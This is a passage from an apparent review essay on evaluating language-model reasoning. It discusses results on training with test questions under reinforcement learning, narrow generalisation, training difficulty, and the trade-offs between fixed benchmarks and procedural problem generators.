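This addresses overfitting to a template more directly than redrawing numbers does, because a method that fits one puzzle fails when the puzzle's rules change, but the experiments don't yet show how well it works. Lacombe and colleagues mixed their data into the training of two models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and both then assigned higher probability to correct answers on a separate set of reasoning tests. They did not compare wide generators with narrow ones, and they left reinforcement learning to future work because these varied problems would need far more training. *Reasoning Core: Designing Broad Procedural Data for Completion-Supervised Reasoning Training* (August 2026), a follow-up, compares generators under matched conditions, but it too trains models on written solutions instead of by reinforcement learning.

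### Training on the test questions themselves

If a model's test score depended on having seen the test questions, training on those questions should give a large advantage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured this advantage. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's official training questions and another directly on its test questions, then tested both on the test questions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning:

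| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| DeepScaler (contest mathematics) | 35.7% | 44.7% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2% | 75.1% | 75.6% |

Training on the test questions gave almost no advantage, and it gave a slightly lower score on two benchmarks. But supervised fine-tuning on the test questions gave a score of 64.2% on MATH, compared with only 42.0% after fine-tuning on training questions with worked solutions.

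Chen and colleagues infer that keeping test questions out of training is no longer enough to measure generalisation in reinforcement learning, and that these benchmarks can't distinguish further progress. The result can also be read more favourably, because a model that does as well on new questions as on familiar ones has generalised to new questions of the same kind, which is what a held-out test is meant to measure. Like a perfect validation score on CLRS-30, the result doesn't show whether the model can handle other kinds of question.

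Reinforcement learning may also give a model little opportunity to memorise, because the model receives only a mark for its own attempts and never reads the correct answer. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in *MATH-Beyond* that base models can already solve nearly all questions on common mathematics benchmarks, given 1,024 attempts at each. If training mostly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it can already produce, the choice of training questions should matter little. The HeadQA results fit this explanation. Training on a tenth of the questions raised the score from 52.2% to 72.2%, most of the total gain, although so few questions could hardly have taught the model much medicine.

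#### Similar questions and changed rules

To test for narrower learning, Chen and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 mathematics problems with very similar content. Its accuracy on the most similar new problems rose from 28.8% to 46.3%. The gain had almost disappeared at the next level of similarity, and on the least similar problems the model scored 2.5 points lower than before training. Each test set had only 80 problems, so that drop amounts to two problems, but the gain clearly disappeared. All the test problems were new, so the model overfitted to a kind of problem, not to particular questions.

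They also rewrote MATH problems with a false rule that the model had to follow, such as a different order of arithmetic operations. The trained 7B model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. In an example they examined, it ignored the new rule and used the standard one. But they give no score for the model before reinforcement learning, so the failure may come from its original training.

#### Easy and hard training questions

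Chen and colleagues then sorted MATH questions into five difficulty levels, trained a separate model on each, and averaged each model's accuracy on the other four levels. The average rose steadily with the difficulty of the training questions, and they concluded that models learn more transferable skills from hard questions.

The averages cover different questions, however. The model trained on level 1 has the easiest level left out of its average, and the model trained on level 5 has the hardest left out. The untrained model's scores on the same levels show how much this matters:

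| Training level | Trained model, other four levels | Untrained model, same four levels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 74.00% | 72.50% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 76.63% | 74.50% | 2.13 |
| 3 | 78.88% | 77.25% | 1.63 |
| 4 | 80.00% | 77.88% | 2.12 |
| 5 (hardest) | 84.13% | 83.38% | 0.75 |

Nearly all of the rise is already present in the untrained model, and training on the hardest level gave the smallest gain. Chen and colleagues also tested all the models on one balanced set of questions and again found an advantage for training on hard questions. But they chose each model's best version by its score on that same set, so this evidence is weak.

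### The case for fixed tests

Fixed tests make results comparable. CLRS-Text introduced a shared benchmark because groups studying longer inputs had each built their own synthetic data, which made their findings hard to compare. A shared generator solves this only if everyone uses the same settings. If one group reports a high score on lists of 20 numbers and another reports a low score on lists of 60, readers can't tell which model is better.

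Gaurav Srivastava and colleagues gave every model problems from the same random seed, 42, so their published evaluation is in practice a fixed test. Since the code is public, anyone could regenerate those problems and train on them. Changing the seed would prevent this but would add noise to comparisons with older scores. Proprietary models answered only 100 problems per task, so a score of 70% on one task has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points.

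People can also check a fixed set of questions one by one, which matters because even well-known benchmarks contain mistakes. One MATH problem is to find all solutions of √(3x + 6) = x + 2. According to Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues, the official answer is only x = 1, although x = −2 is also correct. They found models that reproduced faulty official answers of this kind, which is a strong sign that the benchmark leaked into the training data.

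Generators have faults too, and a single fault can affect thousands of problems. Lacombe and colleagues checked theirs with external solvers, language models and several rounds of human review, but they warn that a small share of problems may still contain errors. But fixing a fault in a generator corrects every problem it produces afterwards, while each faulty question in a fixed test has to be corrected separately.

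Writing a generator from an existing question takes work. Seven people did most of the work of converting the 2,060 MATH questions, and they had to decide which parts of each question could vary without changing the reasoning. For many subjects, writing a generator isn't possible. Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues consider tests of common sense, world knowledge and reading comprehension poor candidates, and Stojanovski and colleagues say the same of tasks that need creativity or extensive knowledge. For these subjects, a fixed set of questions written by people may be the only practical test.

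As a compromise for mathematics, Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues planned to keep their generating programs private and publish three new sets of questions every quarter. Each set would be the same for all models, small enough for people to check, and replaced before leaks could do much damage. But the templates would stay the same between quarters, so someone would still have to write new ones to detect a model that had learned only the existing templates.
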